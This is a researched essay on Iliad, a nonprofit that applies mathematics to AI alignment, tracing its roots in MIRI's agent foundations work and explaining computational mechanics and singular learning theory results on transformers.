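# Iliad and the view that alignment theory must engage with deep learning

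## What Iliad holds and how it differs from MIRI's approach

Iliad is a nonprofit that brings mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists into AI alignment research. It grew out of the ILIAD conferences, which began in Berkeley, California, in 2024. Alongside the conferences, Iliad now runs a course and a research fellowship, incubates research organisations and an academic journal, and has its own research team. It calls its field "applied math for AI alignment" in its programme announcements.

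AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users want. It is hard because training rewards behaviour, not motives, so a system can score well throughout training while its goals differ from what its developers intended. People may discover the difference only when the system is too capable to correct.

Several people around Iliad hold that solving this problem will take mathematical theory, and that the theory has to engage with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced today's AI systems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-organised the first conference and is now Iliad's executive director, has stated this view most directly. Iliad does not require anyone to share it, and many of the people it hosts work differently. Much of their work grew out of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),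 a Berkeley organisation that was doing alignment theory before deep learning dominated AI.

### MIRI's programme and its end

In the textbook model, a rational agent has a probability distribution over states of the world and a utility function that ranks outcomes, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. No physical machine fits this model, because the textbook agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and sits outside its environment, interacting with it only through fixed input and output channels. MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations, in 2014. In much of the work that followed, researchers dropped these assumptions and asked what good reasoning would then require.

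The first assumption raises what MIRI's researchers called the problem of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of one, so it cannot represent uncertainty about an unfinished calculation. Their main result on this problem, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

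Decision theory raised another problem. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, against an exact copy of itself. If it reasons that its choice cannot affect the copy's, it defects, the copy does too, and both do badly. Under functional decision theory, which MIRI also developed, the program chooses as though it were setting the output of the procedure that both players run, so it cooperates. This situation is more realistic for software than for people because anyone can copy a program.

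Self-reference caused another problem. An agent might want to approve a new version of itself only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, so the agent can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own. MIRI's researchers named this the Löbian obstacle.

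They came to group these problems under embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent has no clear boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant placed logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models", along with the question of what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes.

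MIRI's aim in this work was what Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called deconfusion in *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018), which meant making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The work would not directly show anyone how to build an aligned AI, and MIRI did not claim that it would. Soares gave infinity as an example. A ten-year-old, or a good mathematician in 1700, wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens when infinity is subtracted from both sides. A modern student avoids this confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares suspected that people were still as confused about "optimization" and "aiming", which any precise statement of the alignment problem needs, as they had been about infinity before those concepts existed.

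The worry behind this was that people could build a powerful AI without the coherent concepts. Evolution produced human brains without any model of what it was doing. It selected for reproductive fitness, but people pursue ice cream and use birth control, which work against that fitness. A large enough training run might likewise produce a mind whose goals only correlate with the training objective.

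Soares conceded that, for the moment, researchers had to judge whether deconfusion had succeeded mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Iliad's view differs most from MIRI's here, because experiments can show that a theory about trained networks is wrong.

MIRI was open to experiments, and its newer research directions, which began around 2017, involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. But this was not deep learning software. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error. The alternative would be transparent from the start. Soares's reason was that even after great progress in making existing systems more robust, a general AI that worked on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

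Rob Bensinger, a long-time MIRI staff member, later accepted the charge that MIRI had bet against deep learning and lost, and he distinguished two bets. Before deep learning took off, MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not expect neural networks to be a big deal and thought other methods would reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI as an organisation then judged that deep learning could not be aligned and looked for designs that could be, an attempt it thought would probably fail but was worth making. Bensinger added that MIRI remained as pessimistic as ever about aligning deep networks.

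Large language models settled the first of the two bets but not the judgement behind the second, since a system can be very capable and still opaque. Anyone who wants to replace MIRI's programme with a theory of neural networks therefore has to show that such a theory can make the networks intelligible, and the networks' success at other tasks is no evidence of that.

By its own account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then mainly on engineering-heavy directions from 2017 to 2020. After several years of reorientation, it put policy and communications ahead of research, which remained its third priority. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that governments should agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

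The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that Demski had been out of a job for over a month. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, however, one MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency.

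MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they expected to run out of time, not because it neglected neural networks. The concern about time applies to any slow theoretical programme, including one about neural networks.

### The 2023 dialogue

The year before the team left, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023), who wanted the field to grow, discussed what it should become in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*. They used the name for any conceptual or formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, a broader category than MIRI's work on logic and decision theory. They agreed to assume that such work was valuable and to discuss how to strengthen it, though MacDermott also sketched a case for it. He argued that most accounts of how AI might go wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, that existing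 formalisms of agency do little to help, and that few people have yet tried to produce better ones.

Late in the conversation, Gietelink Oldenziel named three things to look for in a researcher. The first is real concern for alignment. Without it, a recruit may drift into making AI more capable, or may use "alignment" as a vague label for a pet topic they already had. The second is belief in theory, which means seeing alignment as a deep technical problem that needs scientific and conceptual progress. On this view, experiments are important, but "pure empirics is not sufficient to guarantee safety". The third is having "swallowed the bitter lesson".

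The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that, over the history of AI, general methods that scale with computing power have beaten methods built on human insight. Gietelink Oldenziel used the phrase loosely to mean accepting that large language models are here and that they matter, and found that researchers who do not accept this were surprisingly common in university AI and machine learning departments. Gietelink Oldenziel also complained more generally of "disinterest in deep learning practice".

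Together, the second and third requirements exclude researchers who study AI systems only by experiment and expect enough testing to make them safe, and theorists who don't care how existing systems came to work. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent is a difficult case for the third requirement. If Sutton is right, an opaque method that scales will outperform a transparent one that doesn't. Soares had partly recognized this, and wanted the new method to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as efficient or as quick to develop. Gietelink Oldenziel's requirements suggest that researchers should instead accept that scalable methods will prevail and build a theory of what they produce.

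Still, these requirements apply to researchers, not to their research. A theorist could meet all three and still prove theorems that no experiment on a network could test. Nora Ammann came closer to a requirement for the work itself, hoping for "tight interfaces/iteration loops" between agent foundations and applied alignment research such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Ammann had also seen researchers become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without any way of connecting them to AI risk.

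Gietelink Oldenziel also made an argument about how science advances. Much of the world once looked unknowable, but some parts, such as the motions of the planets, were simple enough to understand with the tools of the day, and knowledge spread outwards from them. Gietelink Oldenziel argued that this kind of progress comes largely from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that accumulate very specific knowledge over long periods. Outsiders find these groups hard to judge. A group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, with nothing to show anyone who wants the whole answer. Many people who claim such expertise are also frauds or on the wrong track, and Gietelink Oldenziel conservatively estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science is useless or bad. The resulting advice was to think like a venture capitalist and "bet on a broad range of highly specific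 bets".

This is a good argument for variety, but it helps less in deciding which bets to keep. If a real pocket and a mistaken one look alike from outside, a funder who backs twenty of them needs some way to tell them apart. Testing the theories on neural networks would provide one, because an outsider who cannot follow the mathematics can still see whether a predicted structure turned up in a trained model. Gietelink Oldenziel did not make this connection in the dialogue, but it is probably the best reason for holding the two ideas together.

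By contrast, other remarks suggest that theory can be valuable as an example well before anyone tests it. Gietelink Oldenziel observed that Euclid's geometry, as a system of proofs, has had almost no practical application, yet it shaped the thinking of Descartes, Newton and Kant by giving them a model of successful conceptual progress. A course in agent foundations could do something similar by showing academics that the subject has intellectual substance.

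The three also discussed recruitment. Senior alignment researchers usually train junior ones, but MacDermott proposed sending junior people who know the alignment literature to work with established experts in neighbouring fields. The model for this was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had come to alignment through singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that applies to neural networks.

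### What Iliad has done with the view

The first ILIAD conference ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 and drew about 120 people. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024), in *Announcing ILIAD*, had invited researchers to an event "about alignment with a mathematical focus". It had five workshop tracks:

- computational mechanics, James Crutchfield's theory of the structure that an observer needs in order to predict a random process, under Paul Riechers
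- singular learning theory, under Jesse Hoogland
- agent foundations, under Daniel Herrmann
- causal incentives, which uses causal models to study agents and what they have reason to do, under Tom Everitt
- "How It All Fits Together", under John Wentworth

The first two are theories that researchers now apply to trained networks. The next two are about agents in general, which need not be neural networks. This suggests that the conference gave the two kinds of theory equal room, and the organisers called its theme "ecumenical". The listed speakers included Garrabrant, who had left MIRI two months earlier, and Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, two other theorists of agency. The conference's stated goal, to find the "True Names" of AI alignment, also borrows a phrase from agent foundations, where it means a mathematical definition that captures a concept well enough to hold up under heavy optimisation.

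Later conferences kept the mixture. ODYSSEY was held in Berkeley in August 2025, with Garrabrant, Crutchfield, Murfet and Hoogland among the confirmed attendees. The organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the 2026 meeting, AENEID. The announcements for both meetings gave the same list of topics, which kept four of the 2024 subjects and added scalable oversight and debate, two approaches to supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

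The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD consisted of nine workshop papers from the first conference. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) explains why the organisers wanted a journal. Most alignment research now happens at machine learning conferences and inside companies, where it leans towards near-term questions that experiments can answer. They thought this was partly for good reasons, since capable models guide theory and allow "extremely useful empirical testing", but that conceptual, abstract and long-term work lacked a venue. When a reader asked about scope, they replied that they generally wanted to avoid subjects that already had good journals, and gave almost all interpretability as the example. The Proceedings therefore favour papers that are hardest to test on a network. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that Iliad's own publication is not the place to look for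 alignment theory that engages with deep learning.

The training programmes come closer to it. They grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* promised mentors with a record of "connecting deep mathematics with empirical machine learning", which nearly matches Gietelink Oldenziel's second and third requirements. The fellowship that followed offers about three months of mentored research. The Iliad Intensive, a course that normally lasts four weeks, first ran in London in April 2026, with 16 participants from 40 applicants.

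Iliad's released materials for the April course comprise 19 modules, each of which fills a day.

| Cluster | Modules | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | introduction; alignment in practice; reward learning theory |
| Learning | 5 | principles of learning; mysteries of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | machine learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; abstractions and latents |
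| Agency | 4 | reinforcement learning; idealised agency; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | debate; steganography and backdoors; worst-case interpretability |

Learning and interpretability take up nine of the 19 days, and agency takes up four. Some days could be classified differently. Worst-case interpretability concerns neural networks and would raise the nine to ten, while the day on abstractions is as much about agents in general as about networks. An earlier plan had 20 modules and counted reward learning under agency, which made the split nine to five. On any of these counts, the study of trained networks gets about twice as much time as agency. MIRI's own subjects, including the Löbian obstacle, logical induction and functional decision theory, share a single day.

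The course's contributors also justify the two clusters differently. For the learning cluster, they argue that the first general AI systems will probably come from deep learning, and that there is no satisfying theory of why deep learning works. For the agent foundations day, they argue that people must reason about superintelligent agents before such agents exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. The argument for agent foundations is very close to MIRI's, and it is in some tension with a demand for experiments, since nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet.

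Iliad screens course applicants for only part of what Gietelink Oldenziel asked for in 2023. It looks mainly for mathematical expertise, along with research experience, general competence and motivation, and tells applicants to expect more mathematics and less coding than in comparable programmes. The course itself has to teach an interest in deep learning practice.

The programmes have grown quickly. According to Iliad's director of education, the organisation dates from May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by the summer of 2026. The August course had about 37 participants, and applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. Iliad (2026) announced three more fellowship cohorts before the end of the year because "timelines are short". Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in 2026 that superintelligence by Christmas was plausible if companies kept racing. MIRI's leaders had stopped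 funding theory because they thought there was too little time for it, but Iliad, which expects at least as little time, has sped up its training of theorists. Automation may partly explain this difference. Iliad has advertised for engineers to build tools that would automate its research, and machines might develop theory in less time than the decades it takes people.

Iliad has also kept a place for research in MIRI's style. A separate series of small meetings on agent foundations has run alongside the ILIAD conferences. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2025. It listed 17 possible topics, including updateless decision theory, logical counterfactuals and embedded agency, and only inner alignment is directly about trained systems. Iliad ran the next meeting itself. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025),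 in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, described it as a conference on "fundamental, mathematical research into agency", covering decision theory and logical induction as well as learning theory.

Iliad's conduct fits the argument about pockets of expertise better than it fits the third requirement of 2023. An organisation that enforced that requirement would not hold such meetings, but a broad range of bets has to include some that the person placing them finds less promising. The requirement shows more clearly in the organisations that Iliad would like to have more of. Iliad aims to incubate research bets similar to Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks, and Simplex, which applies computational mechanics to them. Gietelink Oldenziel has described both as "fundamental science" approaches, each with a mathematical framework inherited from "a bearded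 ur-figure", Sumio Watanabe for Timaeus and Crutchfield for Simplex. Both frameworks are older than the networks these groups study, and neither Watanabe nor Crutchfield devised his with alignment in mind.

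## Computational mechanics: predicting what a transformer represents

Computational mechanics is perhaps the clearest case of a theory predicting what researchers would find inside a trained network. It grew out of chaos theory in physics and concerns what a predictor has to remember. In Daniel Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers gives its guiding rule as "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". A predictor has to distinguish two histories only when they imply different probabilities for what could follow.

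Riechers, a physicist, and Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex. They started from an experiment that Shai, Marzen, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To work out what an ideal predictor would need to remember, the researchers needed data from a source they understood completely, so they used hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens, not the states.

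Even an observer who knows all the probabilities can only estimate which state the machine is in. The estimate is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given the tokens so far. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update it. For each token x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector η holds the current beliefs, the new beliefs are

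η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state favours one token. On arriving in a state, the machine emits that state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. Multiplying these numbers gives the matrix for token A:

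| | To state 1 (favours A) | To state 2 (favours B) | To state 3 (favours C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. When A appears, the new beliefs are proportional to the column sums, which gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes the beliefs to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If B follows the first A instead, they become about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Seeing B and then A gives the same numbers with the first two exchanged, so the order of the tokens matters.

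Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Updating on A sends every point into a smaller triangle that reaches towards the first corner, and updating on B or C does the same for the other corners. Each new observation applies one of these three maps again. The beliefs that an observer can reach over long sequences therefore form a fractal, made of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

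### The prediction and the test

Shai, Marzen and their co-authors predicted that a transformer trained only to predict Mess3's next token would contain this fractal in its residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Specifically, one fixed linear map would convert the activations after any sequence into the correct beliefs for that sequence. The training data would not include the states, the matrices or the beliefs.

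The mathematics made this plausible but did not guarantee it, so the experiment could have failed. A 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield covers recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one token to the next. To predict the next token as well as possible at every step, such a network has to keep all the information from the past that helps predict the whole future, because any difference between two futures eventually shows up in some next token. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens, so it could discard information and recompute it later. The result also doesn't require the information to be in linear form. One researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved another of the study's prediction tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

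The network was small, with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. After training, the researchers ran every possible input through it, recorded the activations and calculated the correct beliefs. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to those beliefs, where a is the activation vector. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

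A regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing picture by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data, and it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put all the points near the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

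Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same relationship holds for the other tokens and states, so anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can calculate the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear probe therefore cannot show whether a network trained on Mess3 represents the beliefs or the next-token probabilities.

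The 2024 experiments included a second process, Random–Random–XOR or RRXOR, that does separate them. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun with a 0. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it would be if the group had begun with a 1. The first bit therefore doesn't help predict the next token, but it is essential for predicting the one after that.

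RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could not recover the arrangement of these states by regression from any single layer, but they could when they combined the activations from all the layers. They then compared the distances between pairs of belief states in the network with the distances predicted by the theory. The predicted distances accounted for 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. So the network represents distinctions that are not needed to predict the next token. Those distinctions need not reach the last layer, which is used only for that prediction, and this may be why the arrangement is spread across several layers. Combining layers also gives the regression more variables, which makes a good fit easier to get, but that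 would not explain why the distances in the network match those between beliefs so much better than those between next-token probabilities.

### From what the network represents to how

Bayesian updating works in sequence, since the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that a single layer of attention could instead start from the belief of an observer who has seen no tokens and add a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if that token were the only evidence.

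An old token carries less information about the present state than a recent one, so its correction should be smaller. In Mess3, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction for a token n places back shrinks as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. When x is 0.15, each extra step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The attention weights of trained one-layer transformers followed this curve. After attention but before the rest of the layer, the activations formed a different fractal, which the same equations predicted.

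The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign, which a single head cannot produce because attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head predicted worse and formed an incomplete figure. Those with two heads reached the predicted solution, with the heads pushing in opposite directions. This was a harder test than the original fractal, because the theory derived a requirement on the network's design from the statistics of its data.

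The account has gaps. The embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why. The predicted intermediate figure matched well only when each state emitted its favoured token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The 2024 experiment used 0.85, which is outside that range. They described the step that turns the intermediate figure into the final one but did not derive it.

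In another follow-up, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on data from processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. The networks themselves used no quantum computation. A physicist could produce one of these processes, the Bloch Walk, by repeatedly measuring a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. Another, the Moon process, can't be generated by any finite quantum system. Yet a short vector of real numbers, updated after each token, is enough to predict either one.

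For transformers and one of the recurrent types, the researchers compared the angles between beliefs in the networks with the angles in the theory's smallest description. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. For a conventional approximation that uses only the last three tokens, it was between 0.36 and 0.56 on these two processes. The trained networks had evidently not learned that approximation, although the comparison does not rule out every other conventional model. Untrained networks fitted poorly.

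### Splitting the world into parts

The 2024 paper acknowledged that a large network could represent its beliefs only in compressed form, because even a realistic board game has far more possible states than a residual stream has dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, proposed that networks compress by splitting the world into parts and tracking each part separately.

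They tested this with five small processes running side by side. Describing a belief about one process takes two numbers, so five separate beliefs take ten, while a joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief as long as the processes stay independent once the observer has seen each token. The researchers merged the five outputs into one of 432 tokens and gave the network no indication that a token had parts.

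The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. The theory predicted ten for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. Larger networks also kept separate beliefs, even though they had room for the joint one. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the beliefs together and makes tracking them separately inaccurate. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later when the noise was high enough. This suggests that the networks are biased towards separate beliefs and don't use them only because they lack space.

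In a footnote, Shai and colleagues argue that the most advanced models must be under "extreme pressure" to do the same, since they could not otherwise fit much of the world into a finite vector. This is a reasonable argument about what such models need, but the experiments do not show that the models actually do it. The experiments also do not repeat the RRXOR test, because the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the probabilities for that part's next output.

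### Whether the network uses its beliefs

A linear fit can find information that plays no role in a network's computation. The 2024 paper acknowledged that it showed only that the beliefs were present. To show that a network uses them, researchers have to change them and see whether its predictions change accordingly.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did this with small transformers trained on two processes that respond to each other's outputs. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2026 study of factoring. The team replaced the network's belief about one process with the one a different sequence would have produced, and left its belief about the other process unchanged. If the network relied on these beliefs, its predictions should have moved to those Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief. They moved about 98 per cent of the way. This is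 good evidence that the network used its beliefs for that pair of processes, but the method did not work on every process the team tried.

After further training, a network can also keep representing information that it has largely stopped using. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict tokens and then to choose actions whose reward depended on only part of the hidden state. After the networks were fine-tuned on examples of correct choices, a probe could recover the unrewarded information relevant to predicting the next token 98 per cent as well as before. However, the networks' choices were only 15 per cent as sensitive to the unrewarded information as they had been. When the networks were instead trained using reward, with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, their choices continued to depend on that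 information.

Developers of AI assistants train their models further after the initial prediction stage, so finding a belief in such a model would not show that the belief guides the model's behaviour. This limits what the work on belief states can yet offer alignment, because most of it concerns models trained only to predict, and little of it so far addresses goals.

### Evidence from real language models

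In all these experiments, the researchers chose the process and trained a network on it. Balcells and colleagues, several of them from Simplex, also chose the processes, but they tested six existing open language models, with roughly two to nine billion parameters, without training them further. They prompted the language models with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, and the language models had to infer the process from the prompt. They used 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data.

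Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. Results were mixed for a third family, and the comparison is impossible for the fourth, Mess3. Inserting a different belief moved the models' predictions towards those that belief implied, but inserting unrelated beliefs did not. These findings are the best evidence that the 2024 result is not limited to tiny networks.

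The researchers acknowledge that the work has limits. Changing a belief also changes the next-token probabilities it contains, and that change alone might explain the effect on the output. It is unresolved whether the other information in the belief influences later predictions. The smallest model did worse on some tests, and the selected processes were unusually predictable.

Linear maps may also be too simple for some beliefs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that language models' beliefs about the parameters μ and σ lay on curved surfaces. Interventions that followed these surfaces caused fewer unintended changes than standard linear ones.

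Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text. Simplex replies that the theory still applies, since a hidden Markov model can describe any source of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states. But this generality makes the theory harder to test. On Mess3, the wrong figure would have counted against the prediction, whereas on English, a failed search for belief states might only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong ones.

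In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief geometries in Google's Gemma-2-9B model, with Simplex's support. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Grouping related features yielded 13 candidates whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. If a candidate represents a real belief state, position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

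Only one of the five candidates also had support from an intervention. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner changed the generated text to match that person, with a score of 0.419 compared with 0.358 for the best random group. But this candidate passed the predictive test only near the corners and failed it in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and confirming them would require text in which researchers already know the hidden variable.

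## Singular learning theory: predicting which solutions training finds

Singular learning theory (SLT) addresses why training should arrive at an ideal predictor instead of a cruder one. Computational mechanics describes what an ideal predictor has to remember, but does not explain why training would find it. Sumio Watanabe has developed SLT over more than two decades as a theory of Bayesian learning for models that include neural networks. Timaeus, founded by Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, applies it to trained networks.

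### Why counting parameters fails

In ordinary statistics, each setting of a model's parameters gives a different prediction. The Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to each setting given the data, narrows to a bell curve around the best setting as data accumulate. The number of parameters then measures the model's complexity.

Neural networks don't meet this condition. For example, suppose a two-layer network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and the correct output is always zero. The network is perfect whenever w₁ or w₂ is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross, which no bell curve fits. Statisticians call such models singular.

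Watanabe's measure of complexity replaces the number of parameters with a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss, the error that training reduces, is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a positive integer that matters less, and λ is the learning coefficient.

If a model's error is w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with error below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor. The tiny network's error is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is small whenever either parameter is small. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area with error below ε is 2√ε(2 + log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks this area only by a factor of about six.

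Both models have two parameters, but the network is effectively simpler because the data constrain it less. λ is d/2 when the data constrain all d parameters of a model, and lower when some directions are unconstrained. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. It therefore describes the solution rather than how the parameters are written.

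### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe showed that after n samples, to leading order,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the best solution in the region and the logarithm is natural. Lower free energy means higher probability. The cost of inaccuracy grows in proportion to n and the cost of complexity only with its logarithm, so a simple, inaccurate solution can be more probable at first and lose its lead later.

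Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 25.

| Samples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,194.2 | 1,230.3 |
| 54,500 | 5,722.6 | 5,722.6 |
| 100,000 | 10,330.3 | 10,287.8 |

The switch happens when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 5/0.001 = 5,000. It is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 10,000 samples, the free energy gap of 36 makes the simple solution more than a quadrillion times as probable as the other. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition.

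If the two solutions had exactly the same loss, there would be no switch, because the simple solution's advantage would be 5 log n, which keeps growing with more data.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for a few kinds of network, such as deep linear networks. For three-layer networks in general, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound. Researchers therefore have to estimate λ for large networks, and they call its value around the parameters that training reached the local learning coefficient (LLC).

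The standard method starts from the trained parameters and takes many small random steps. A pull towards lower loss and a second pull back towards the starting point keep the steps from wandering off. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where β sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss. If the network has many directions in which it can move without harm, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

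The result depends on how far the steps go, which is a serious problem in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the method in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. With the standard pull, the steps moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull. Some published estimates for models of this size may therefore describe a much wider region than the neighbourhood of the trained solution.

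### What the theory predicted

Watanabe's formula describes a posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. To connect the two, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a sudden change in a network during training corresponds to a switch in the posterior. If they are right, training should proceed from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and the LLC should rise as the loss drops.

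Hoogland and colleagues found transitions of this kind in small transformers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that small language models first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer phrases, then more complex abilities such as induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text). SLT predicted the rise in complexity, but not these particular stages or their order.

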